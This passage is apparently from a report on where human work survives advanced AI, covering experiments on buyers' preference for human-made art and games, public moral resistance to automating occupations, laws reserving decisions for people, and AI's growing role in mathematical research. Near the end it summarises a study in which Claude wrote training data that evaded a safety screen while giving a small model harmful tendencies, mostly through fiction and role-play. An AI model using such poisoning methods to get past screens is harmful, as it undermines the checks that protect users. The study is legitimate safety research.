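The effect was much weaker in auctions where the experimenters barred the people who wanted the shirt least. Bidders apparently cared whether someone excluded might have wanted the shirt more than they did. In an online study with an art print, the median offer rose by 50 per cent when participants knew that only 60 of the 100 would be allowed to buy.

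None of these experiments compared human work with machine work. A company could exploit the desire for exclusivity by stopping an automated production line after a hundred shirts. Exclusivity creates work for people only if buyers value it more in things made by people.

Imas and Graelin Mandel tested that by asking people to bid for art prints with different descriptions of AI's part in making them. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of human-made work and 21 per cent to the value of AI-generated work. Imas put the contrast more strongly to Patel, saying that an AI print was worth the same whether there was one copy or 500. He thinks this is because people assume a machine could always produce the work again, whatever the seller promises.

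*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) reports that Mandel and Imas also found that even slight AI involvement disproportionately lowered a work's value. That would make it harder for artists who use AI for a small part of their work to charge the price of fully human work.

### Computer games designed by people and by AI

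A larger experiment found no human premium. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, ran three preregistered studies with 1,025 Americans between July and September 2026. They wanted to know whether people have better taste than AI, and so design things that other people like more, and whether buyers prefer human products regardless of quality.

In the first study, 296 people each designed three computer games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, for example one with falling blocks, and told an AI coding agent how to improve it. They could play the new version and ask for more changes, up to three rounds. To produce games without human designers, the researchers had another AI model write a single message to the same coding agent, without being able to test or revise the game.

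Each participant then stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it came from. A random draw set the price, as in the T-shirt experiment. On average, participants offered $0.47 for games designed by AI and $0.37 for games designed by people.

Buyers also valued the AI's games above those made by professionals, so the amateurs' inexperience does not explain the result. For the second study, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 180 creative professionals, 51 from video games and the rest graphic designers or content creators. In the third, 549 new buyers valued games by professionals, amateurs and AI. The professionals' games did worse than the AI's by 0.16 standard deviations, a small but statistically clear gap. Buyers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative than those of either human group. No elite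 group of human designers made games that beat the AI's best.

The AI may have won by having more ideas. Its message to the coding agent averaged 235 words, while professional designers wrote 89 words per game across all their messages and amateurs wrote 60. Amateurs had predicted that their games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game.

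To test for a preference for human work, the researchers told only some buyers who had designed each game. Uninformed buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human designers' games, and informed buyers offered 6.0 cents more. The difference between these figures is well within what chance would produce. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference. The uninformed buyers had not guessed which games were designed by people, since they put the chance of a human designer at 59 per cent for AI games and 58 per cent for human games.

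The experiment also measured how the designers felt about their work, which sales figures don't include. Nearly nine in ten at least moderately enjoyed the work, and four in five were at least moderately proud of their game. People who watched the AI design a game went on to make better games themselves but took less pride in them. If an economy gave this work to AI, it would have better games and higher measured output, but the designers would lose a job they liked.

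### Why the experiments disagree

Unlike the games, a print can be unique. Anyone can copy a game, so its buyer gets nothing that others can't have. If people value human work more because it is exclusive, labeling a game as human-made should add little to its value.

Another possibility is that buyers did not regard any of the games as human work. The human designers used AI to write their code, and Conlon and Schwardmann told informed buyers this. If even a little AI involvement spoils an artwork, both kinds of game may have seemed like AI products. An experiment with hand-coded games could test this.

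Surveys alone probably exaggerate how much more people would pay for human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), a survey about creative work, 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for something human-made. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson tested what people do when they have to give up money or work. They gave 654 participants a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI and asked how much money and work they would give to finish reading it. The AI label lowered readers' opinion of the story but not how much they would give to finish it. Yet almost 40 per cent said afterwards that they would have paid less for an AI story.

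Labels do sometimes affect what people will pay. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) describes two experiments from 2024. In one, which used only electronic dance music, an AI label did not lower listeners' ratings. In the other, which included pop, people preferred AI songs to human ones on average, but learning that AI had made a song reduced both their wish to hear it again and the amount they would pay. Most of this effect came from pop listeners, perhaps because they care more about who is singing. Songs are as easy to copy as games, so uniqueness cannot fully explain the effect.

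How sellers present the work may also matter. Columbia Business School reports an exercise in which people valued art labelled as AI-made 62 per cent less than art labelled as human-made. The human label helped only when people saw the two kinds side by side. Many buyers in the games experiment valued both kinds of game, one after another, and still paid no premium, so a lack of contrast probably doesn't explain that result.

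Waikar (2025) reports in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* that AI images raised sales on a popular image platform and crowded out human creators. Some buyers may have regretted the artists' departure, but too few paid for human work to prevent it.

All these studies concern products that a person can make without meeting the buyer, as novelists do. A nurse has to be with the patient, so a label's failure to sell computer games is poor evidence that patients would accept a machine in place of a nurse. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that buyers might value human work more if they knew the maker.

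Imas uses Starbucks as his example for personal contact. The company tried to run its cafés with more automation and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each shop. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded customers to stay longer. Since the company changed the furniture as well as the staffing, it's hard to know how much the baristas contributed. Imas told Patel that researchers should ask people what they would pay for the same service with and without a person doing one task, such as delivering a diagnosis. Without such data, nobody can say which jobs belong to the relational sector.

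### Everyday tasks and care

Surveys of what people would hand over to AI give a rough idea of where they might want a person. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. For one task in each area, each person rated how much they would want AI to do if it could do the whole task, from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it).

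People were most willing to delegate travel (an average of 2.40) and communication (2.37), and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support (1.51). For mental health, 31.8 per cent of answers were "none", compared with 10.4 per cent for travel, though one in ten favoured leaving the entire task to AI. Everyone in the survey had used AI and most had a positive view of it, so the wider public may be more reluctant.

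Keeping a task away from AI does not always create a job. Someone who insists on writing their own birthday messages won't hire a person to write them. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less of it, which suggests they wanted to do some tasks themselves. The survey also measured what they would pay for an AI service, not for a human one. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.41 for human workers, 3.43 for teams of people and AI, and 3.02 for AI alone. Many clients might therefore accept a therapist who relied heavily on AI, and such a therapist could perhaps see more clients.

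Care already provides a growing number of jobs. Private health care and social assistance employed 23.9 million Americans in June 2026, about 15 per cent of payroll employment. Over the year to July, employers in these fields added roughly 51,000 jobs a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects them to add nearly two million jobs between 2024 and 2034, including about 740,000 for home health and personal care aides. Most of this growth comes from an ageing population, more chronic disease and greater demand for paid childcare, so it is weak evidence of how people would choose between a person and a capable machine.

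People could benefit from much more human attention than they get now. Cutting class sizes in American schools by a fifth would take about 920,000 extra teachers. AI could make such improvements more affordable by taking over paperwork, but a hospital that saves its nurses two hours a day can either give patients longer visits or employ fewer nurses.

People who want care can't always pay for it. A young child can't buy better schooling, and an old person may need help only after their savings have run out. Home health and personal care aides earned a median of $17.21 an hour in May 2025, despite strong demand for their work. The number of care jobs after AGI would depend heavily on what governments and insurers chose to fund, as well as on what patients preferred.

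### Proof of human origin

Buyers who want human work must be able to recognise it, and the buyers of computer games could not. If AI products can pass as human ones, dishonest sellers can charge the premium too, and customers will eventually stop trusting claims that a person did the work. McGurk and Khachaturov therefore expect certification bodies and "human-made" labels to become important. The Authors Guild has already introduced its own label in response to the flood of AI-made books, according to an article by Abel and Johnson on WordDisk.

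Certifying human work is harder than detecting AI, because most future work is likely to involve both people and AI. Content Credentials, an existing technology, attaches to a file a secure record of its history, edits and any use of AI. The record does not show how much a person contributed, because an illustrator who spent a week revising a picture and one who accepted the first suggestion might have used the same tools.

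McGurk and Khachaturov propose asking whether a person's judgement, attention, responsibility or authorship is part of what the customer is buying. By that standard, a novelist who used AI to check spelling would still be selling human work. A counsellor who read out an AI system's replies probably would not, even though a person was in the room with the client.

Current law gives buyers only limited help. Friedrichsen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act does not require a label for every use of AI. A musician can use AI to generate lyrics or a backing track without saying so, as long as a person keeps final control of the whole process.

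Strict proof requirements could harm the people they are meant to protect. If an author had to record every keystroke to show that a book was theirs, certification would become a form of surveillance. McGurk and Khachaturov suggest limited statements about who did what, without continuous monitoring. They also want workers to be able to move their certificates between platforms. Suppose a potter can sell a mug for $20 without a certificate and $30 with one. If buyers trust only one platform's certificate, that platform can charge the potter almost all of the extra $10.

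Premium human work might have few customers. McGurk and Khachaturov expect most of the demand to come from people made rich by AI and from institutions that need a person to take responsibility. These customers could pay a few workers very well without employing many. Care workers, who are disproportionately women, migrants and people on low incomes, might gain little even if society came to value human care more.

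A music streaming subscriber who wants to pay more for a human singer cannot do so through the subscription, and can only play that singer's songs more often. Streaming services collected $20.4 billion in 2024, 69 per cent of the recorded music industry's revenue, and passed on about 70 per cent of that money to artists and their labels according to their share of streams. A million AI songs with one play each therefore earn as much as one song with a million plays.

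## Which decisions do people think a human ought to make?

Unlike a preference, which is about what people want for themselves, a moral belief is about what ought to happen, so it also applies to other people's choices. A listener who prefers human singers can accept that others enjoy AI songs. But someone who believes that only a person should send another person to prison will object to a machine doing it in any court, even if the machine is cheaper and the defendant doesn't mind.

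In practice, as Susskind accepts, it is hard to tell a preference for a human from a moral belief that a human ought to do the work. A mother who turns down a robot nanny may think a person would be better company for her son, or that it is wrong to leave any child with a machine. One test is whether she would object to her neighbours hiring the robot. The difference matters for employment because a preference creates work only when somebody pays for it, while a moral belief can become a law that binds even people who would happily use the machine.

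### Moral judgement, responsibility and solidarity

Some philosophers, following Immanuel Kant, hold that people are rational creatures with a capacity for moral judgement that a machine could only imitate. Suppose an AI system sentences burglars more consistently than any judge, gives reasons that lawyers find persuasive, and is lenient where a wise judge would be. People could no longer object that it judges badly, but they could still object that it doesn't understand what it is doing, because it has no idea what six years away from one's children is like. A magistrate with forty cases to hear in a morning may not be thinking about that either, so appointing a person makes moral judgement possible but doesn't guarantee it.

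Another argument is that only a person can be morally responsible for a decision. A judge who jails an innocent man may feel remorse, has to face criticism and could lose her post. A more accurate machine would jail fewer innocent people, but nobody would be to blame in the same way for those it did jail. However, a person may be able to take responsibility without deciding each case. The ministers who adopted a sentencing system could answer for all its sentences, much as a health minister answers for a vaccination programme without giving any injections. Who would have to pay compensation is a separate, legal question.

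John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, bases his argument on solidarity between the judge and the person judged, who both have a rational nature and the opportunity to exercise it. A human judge has to obey the same laws as the defendant, knows what it is to be tempted, and could one day be on trial herself. Making a machine more accurate would not put it in that position, so this argument is the hardest to defeat by building a better machine. It is also the narrowest, because it applies to sentencing and perhaps to dismissing an employee, but hardly to choosing a protein for a kidney drug to block. Even in court, a defendant might prefer a better chance of acquittal to solidarity with the judge.

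Defenders of human judges sometimes add that people can explain their decisions. Susskind expects this argument to fail well before AGI. A doctor justifying a diagnosis may start with the textbook, but if her patient keeps asking, she will probably appeal to instinct and experience. An AI system might give a fuller explanation, though the patient would still need a way to know whether it was true.

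### When the machine decides better

Susskind thinks that if an argument for keeping a person takes outcomes into account, there must be some level of technical progress at which the machine's results are so good that they outweigh every reason for keeping a person. An argument only about the process can still hold however much the machine improves, but he expects its supporters to find it harder to believe as the machine's advantage grows.

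Suppose judges decide 10,000 bail applications a year and wrongly jail 300 people, while a machine would wrongly jail 30. Someone who would accept up to 100 extra wrongful detentions a year to keep human judgement should switch to the machine, because keeping the judges results in 270 more. Someone who would accept any number should keep the judges.

But if the judges wrongly jailed only 80 people, even a perfect machine would spare only 80, so the person with a limit of 100 would keep the judges however good the technology became. Susskind's claim is therefore too strong. Arguments based on outcomes fail where people often make serious mistakes, or where a machine would also be much faster or cheaper, but they can hold where people already do well. For example, a registrar who conducts weddings rarely gets anything important wrong, so there is little a machine could improve.

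The main objection to keeping people in charge is that refusing better decisions leads some people to die or lose their liberty, and that those who insist on the principle are seldom the ones harmed. In the bail example, 270 people go to jail so that a human can decide. Courts already accept some harm for the sake of a fair process. They require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which lets some violent people go free and hurt others. But that rule protects defendants, whereas a ban on better machines would leave some defendants worse off.

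Letting each defendant choose between a judge and a machine would answer part of this objection, but it would not satisfy someone who believes a community owes every defendant a human judge. Another compromise would let the machine order a release but never a detention. It could then free most of the people judges had wrongly jailed, and nobody would go to jail on a machine's decision alone, but the public would have to accept any crimes committed by people it wrongly released. Armies could similarly let a machine call off a strike but not launch one.

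Better performance also doesn't determine what a machine should try to achieve. Bail decisions, for example, require weighing the harm of jailing an innocent person against the harm of releasing someone who then commits an assault. Past cases can help a machine predict assaults, but they cannot show how many nights of wrongful detention are as bad as one assault. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if people cannot interfere with a machine, they had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. Susskind finds that most writers on this problem, now known as AI alignment, assume that people ought to solve it, although in 2022 OpenAI planned to train AI systems to do alignment research. Even if a machine could predict what people would choose after careful thought, people would still have to decide whether to let its prediction replace their choice.

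### Occupations the public would keep human

In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Friis and Riley of Harvard Business School tried to measure how much resistance to AI is moral. They surveyed 2,357 American adults, with quotas to match the census, and collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations. Participants rated each occupation in their sample twice, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. They also rated how morally repugnant (wrong whatever the benefits) it would be to use AI in that occupation.

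The public supported automating 30 per cent of occupations with the AI of the time and 58 per cent with a superior AI. People regarded automating another 12 per cent as morally repugnant and rejected it however well the AI performed. They did not support automating the remaining 30 per cent or so even with a superior AI, but did not regard doing so as morally repugnant.

On a repugnance scale from 1 to 7, the occupations with the highest and lowest scores included:

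| Occupation | Repugnance of using AI |
|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 |
| Childcare staff | 5.86 |
| Family and couples therapists | 5.64 |
| Judges and hearing officers in government agencies | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

The high score for judges fits the philosophers' arguments. The score for athletes is more surprising, because a robot sprinter would make a race pointless but would not obviously wrong anyone. Some participants may have used the moral scale to express a strong preference, in which case 12 per cent overestimates purely moral resistance.

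Each occupation also received only about 25 ratings on average, so the position of any single job is uncertain. The participants were judging an AI they had to imagine, and they weren't told how many wrongful detentions or missed illnesses would result from refusing to use it. Some might change their minds if they or their relatives were harmed as a result. Others might object only after seeing a machine do the job, for example at a funeral.

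Some people outside the United States also object to automated care. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, cites a 2018 study by Arai in which Japanese respondents opposed using AI to raise children or provide personal care.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes school psychologists and fraud examiners as jobs where AI is capable but meets moral resistance. People would accept more automation of cashiers' and conveyor operators' work than the technology can yet deliver. Friis and Riley also found that occupations with more public resistance tend to pay better and to employ disproportionately many White and female workers. Laws based on these attitudes would often protect people who were already relatively well paid, though childcare workers are a clear exception.

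### Offices that law and policy reserve for people

Some governments have already reserved certain decisions for people, for varying reasons. In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that lets judges use AI for assistance but bars it from replacing them in deciding cases, however advanced the technology becomes. This rule is almost purely about who makes the decision, since no test result could qualify AI to replace a judge.

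Section 155 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person, meaning a human being rather than another company. Parliament wanted to prevent companies from hiding behind other companies, so that the authorities could always find somebody to hold to account. Although Parliament was not thinking of AI, the rule also prevents AI systems from filling an entire board. It does not require the human director to make any particular decision.

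In medicine, legislators have begun to specify what the licensed person must do. An Illinois law of August 2025, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, bans AI from making independent therapeutic decisions and from conducting therapy with clients. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork, but they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts before using it. The law exempts religious counselling, so it does not protect the clergy, the occupation with the highest repugnance score.

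The US Department of Defense lets machines decide more. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each strike, so a commander could meet that standard by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, and then letting the weapon select what to hit.

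### The US and Chinese statements of November 2026

A broader promise followed a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that fired on a single lorry without human approval would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Under either version, "involved" could mean anything from choosing the target to watching a screen.

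China's written account is broader and vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military decisions or report that Trump agreed with Xi. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement Bessent described.

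An earlier summit produced a written list of results that did not include human control. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) records that in September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These could help the two sides work out what human involvement means. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has yet explained how the military understanding would work. Binding international rules look unlikely for now, since Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

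After Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in November 2024, the White House published a statement saying both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### How many jobs reserved decisions could support

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people work in the occupations that Friis and Riley found to be off limits. The United States has about 160 million payroll jobs. If those occupations, which make up 12 per cent of all occupations, also held 12 per cent of the jobs, they would employ about 19 million people. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because occupations differ widely in size. For example, there are far more childcare workers than family therapists.

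Even protected occupations include tasks that workers would like to automate. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), American workers were positive about automating 46.1 per cent of their tasks, even after considering that they might lose their jobs or enjoy their work less. The most common reason they gave was to free up time for more valuable work. If automation removed the same share of working time from the protected occupations and demand stayed the same, the 19 million jobs would shrink to about 10 million. Demand could also grow, for example if parents wanted smaller groups in nurseries.

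Jobs kept for humans so that a person makes the decision would employ far fewer people than care work. The United States has fewer than 50,000 judges and hearing officers. The UK has millions of companies, but one person can be a director of many of them, and a directorship can involve little work and no pay. An army may need an officer to authorise a strike without needing human pilots, mechanics or analysts. Most of the jobs that moral beliefs could protect are therefore in care, where the person's presence is a large part of the service.

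The number of people needed also depends on how much of each decision the person makes. Suppose a government receives a million appeals over welfare benefits each year, and the law requires a person to decide each one. If an official spends ten hours reading the file and hearing the claimant, and works 1,600 hours a year, the government needs 6,250 officials. If an AI system prepares each decision and an official spends two minutes approving it, the government needs 21. Both arrangements could satisfy a law that requires only that a person make the decision.

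To have real discretion, the official needs the evidence, enough time to consider it and the authority to reach a different result without being punished for it. A claimant who wants a human being to hear her case gets that from the ten-hour official. The two-minute official gives her little more than a name at the bottom of a letter, and he probably wouldn't notice a mistake.

Better AI would also put pressure on the ten-hour officials. If the system is right more often than they are, they will usually make the outcome worse when they overrule it. A ministry that judges its officials by their error rate will discourage them from disagreeing with the system, and will eventually question paying for the ten hours. It has a reason to keep paying only if it values the hearing itself, or if the officials decide something the error rate doesn't measure, such as how much hardship should excuse a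 missed deadline.

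## What do people still do when AI carries out research?

No law requires a person to prove a theorem or discover an enzyme, so people keep a part in research only if they contribute something or if others care who did the work. A project usually involves choosing a question, finding ideas that might answer it, running any experiments, checking the results, understanding them and taking credit. By December 2026, AI was finding the ideas behind some of the most important results in mathematics, while people still chose most of the questions and argued over who deserved credit. Mathematics has the clearest record because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check every step.

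### Two proofs from late 2026

On 2 December Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for moving every point of a space. Turning a room about a vertical axis, for example, moves most of its points but keeps the points on the axis where they are, so the axis is an "invariant" part of the room. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every operator of a standard kind has such a part in a Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) that has infinitely many dimensions. The answer is no, because the proof constructs an operator that has none.

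According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the argument for the claimed counterexample, and Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation.

A month earlier the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, named after the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. It implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the company's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. A proof-checking program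 certified it. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also worked through the proof and understood it.

### Choosing the question

People had posed both problems, and those behind the year's other famous results, long before AI solved them. In November Anthropic and OpenAI proved within hours of each other that two classes of computing problem, VP and VNP, are different, as Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the result as a step that many experts expected to come before any solution to P versus NP, the most practically important open problem in computer science.

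Two companies solved the same problem on the same day, which is better evidence of what they want to be known for than of what questions AI can ask. A famous problem is a convenient test because experts already agree that it is hard and that the answer matters. If an AI system posed a new question and answered it, somebody would first have to decide whether the question was any good.

AI systems sometimes answer a question that nobody set them. An Anthropic staff member told Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely connected with prime numbers. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude failed but improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros that behave as the hypothesis predicts. The question it answered was close to the one it was given, so this is only weak evidence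 that AI can set a research agenda.

Some mathematicians worry that people will lose control of the research agenda in practice, even if they formally keep it. In June 2026, 16 researchers from 15 universities published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. According to The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*, they fear that mathematicians will come to favour questions because a machine can answer them. For example, a department might drop a deep problem that AI can't make progress on and take up twenty shallow ones that AI can solve quickly.

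Torres (2026) reports in *No. 031*, a newsletter about AI and science, that a group of geometers has advised doctoral students to keep authority over which questions matter. That advice applies even if AI is better than people at choosing questions. A researcher could keep the authority and still approve whatever the system suggested, as a company's board can with management's proposals.

### Finding the ideas

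AI has taken over most of the work at this stage, though how much people contribute varies from case to case. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. On 20 November he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, again working with Claude. Anthropic's account of its August result gives more detail about the human contribution. Claude doubted its finding and reached the final result only after Anthropic staff gave it some encouraging prompts. The prompts may have been decisive, but writing them required little mathematics, and a program could send them automatically.

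Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging any use of AI rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August. Only 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half disclosed an AI contribution, according to Quanta's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Some of this increase may reflect greater honesty, since the Leiden Declaration asked mathematicians in June to disclose all use of AI. But authors who fear for their reputations may still leave it out.

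### Experiments and the CRISPR-like enzymes

In September Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched existing DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Together the agents ran for about 20,000 hours, roughly the number that ten people work in a year. As of early October nobody knew what the enzymes did, and finding out usually means making them in a laboratory and testing them.

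Claude's share of the discovery is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

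Anthropic's reply addresses copying but not how much people guided the agents. If a biologist told the agents which gene families to examine and what an interesting result would look like, she did much of the thinking herself, whereas the agents did more of it if she asked only for something new. A full record of her instructions would show which happened. Anthropic published such detailed transcripts for its August result in mathematics.

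### Checking the results

Proof checking is now largely automatic. Lean is a programming language in which a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Go Check Yourself, a website that audits solutions to famous problems, rebuilt Claude's Lean proof of the invariant subspace result and ran it through three independent checking programs, all of which accepted it.

The auditors also checked that Lean would reject a false claim. The original problem concerns only "closed" parts of the space, meaning parts that contain all the points on their edges. Without that condition the result is false, because every operator has some invariant part. When the auditors deleted the condition, Lean rejected the proof.

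Lean can check a proof, but it cannot check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed similar operators on Banach spaces, a broader class where angles may not be defined, so a proof about those spaces would have been correct but not new. Go Check Yourself therefore expanded every definition in the formal statement to confirm that it concerned Hilbert spaces. Checking the definitions is much less work than reading the 3,753 lines of Lean in the proof, and AI could help with that check too.

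Machine checking also caught a human mistake. In 2023, Enflo and Charles Neville separately claimed that every operator of this kind on a Hilbert space has an invariant part. Claude's counterexample shows both were wrong. Most sciences have nothing like Lean, and checking their results can take far more work than producing them.

### Understanding the answer

A proof can be checked without people understanding it. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis as four pages and an archive of 17 million lines of Lean. Reading the archive at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take 590 days.

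In a declaration of 11 September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' pursuit of famous problems. One of them, Terence Tao, posted the text on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems but regard solving problems as a means to understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new method, and other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it until students could learn it from a textbook. AI companies often rush to announce an answer without isolating the new idea or citing the work it builds on. The medallists fear that the mass production of true-or-false answers will stifle new ideas.

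More than 7,000 people signed "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks its objections will seem less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that ideas of mathematical understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, took decades and thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. A "village" of mathematicians might likewise share the work of interpreting an AI proof.

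People are already explaining and revising mathematics produced by AI. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation of Claude's operator. Volunteers are revising the write-ups of hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, adding missing citations and clarifying proofs. This work may not last for people, since Claude has already revised its own August paper to make the proof clearer.

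In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Henry Cohn argues that understanding and usefulness can't be separated, because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. An engineer might ask whether a bridge will stand up to a steady wind when the danger comes from gusts, and get a correct answer to the wrong question. This is a good reason to involve someone who understands bridges, but a weaker reason to insist on a human, because a capable AI system could ask about the gusts.

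András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, disagrees with the medallists about what research is for. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that research should enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries. He wants to preserve people's ability to explore mathematics, but he would not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He admits that he fears for his own job, and thinks that recent statements often confuse such fears with the purpose of research.

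If the purpose of mathematics is for people to understand it, a machine can't do it for them any more than it can exercise for them. People would then still do mathematics after AGI, but they might not be paid for it. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in work on the Navier-Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, called AI's progress "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Chess players kept their audience after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Few people pay to watch mathematicians prove theorems, so mathematicians would probably depend on universities and governments that valued human understanding for its own sake, or on students who wanted a human teacher.

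### Authorship and credit

Mathematicians who get credit for a result are traditionally also responsible for its correctness. The Leiden Declaration lists this link among the values to be protected, and recommends that mathematicians take personal responsibility for whatever they publish and not list AI systems as authors. Unlike a mathematician, who can lose her reputation by publishing a false theorem, Claude has no comparable career to damage.

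Companies and researchers have not settled on one convention:

- In February four theoretical physicists listed Kevin Weil, an OpenAI employee, as a co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, according to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett in *What does generative AI mean for science?*
- OpenAI signs its mathematical papers as a company.
- Anthropic named Claude as the author of the invariant subspace paper, but Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis under his own name. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) accordingly gave him the credit and described Claude as a tool that had helped him.

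The last two results came from the same company within two weeks of each other. The different names may reflect how much a person contributed to each, but readers can't tell from the names alone.

Ordinary citation practice may also cause human credit to fade. Mathematicians cite the results they use directly, but not usually the earlier results on which those depend. In the blog post *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman expects AI proofs to multiply faster than human ones. If a new proof cites three AI papers that each relied on human work, the human work won't appear in its references, even though everyone followed the normal rules. He sees nothing in the recommendations of the declaration itself that would prevent this.

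Credit matters because universities use it to decide whom to hire. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all the respondents answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, so the figure might now be higher. The survey measured young mathematicians' expectations and doesn't show that universities have cut jobs. But students who expect no job may leave anyway, and then fewer people will be able to read what the machines produce.

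### Research inside AI companies

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. This research suits AI agents because they can run most of the experiments on computers, without waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic investigated whether training data could pass a safety screen and still give a model harmful tendencies. They told Claude to write such data for a small research model and let Claude practise against the screen. After enough attempts Claude succeeded, mostly by writing fiction and role-play. The researchers chose the danger to study and set up the test, while Claude devised and refined the methods of attack.

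The work on the zeta function followed a similar pattern, with people doing more at the beginning and the end than in the middle. A staff member set the challenge, Claude did the mathematics and wrote a paper, and Anthropic then published an informal note with a shorter version of the proof.

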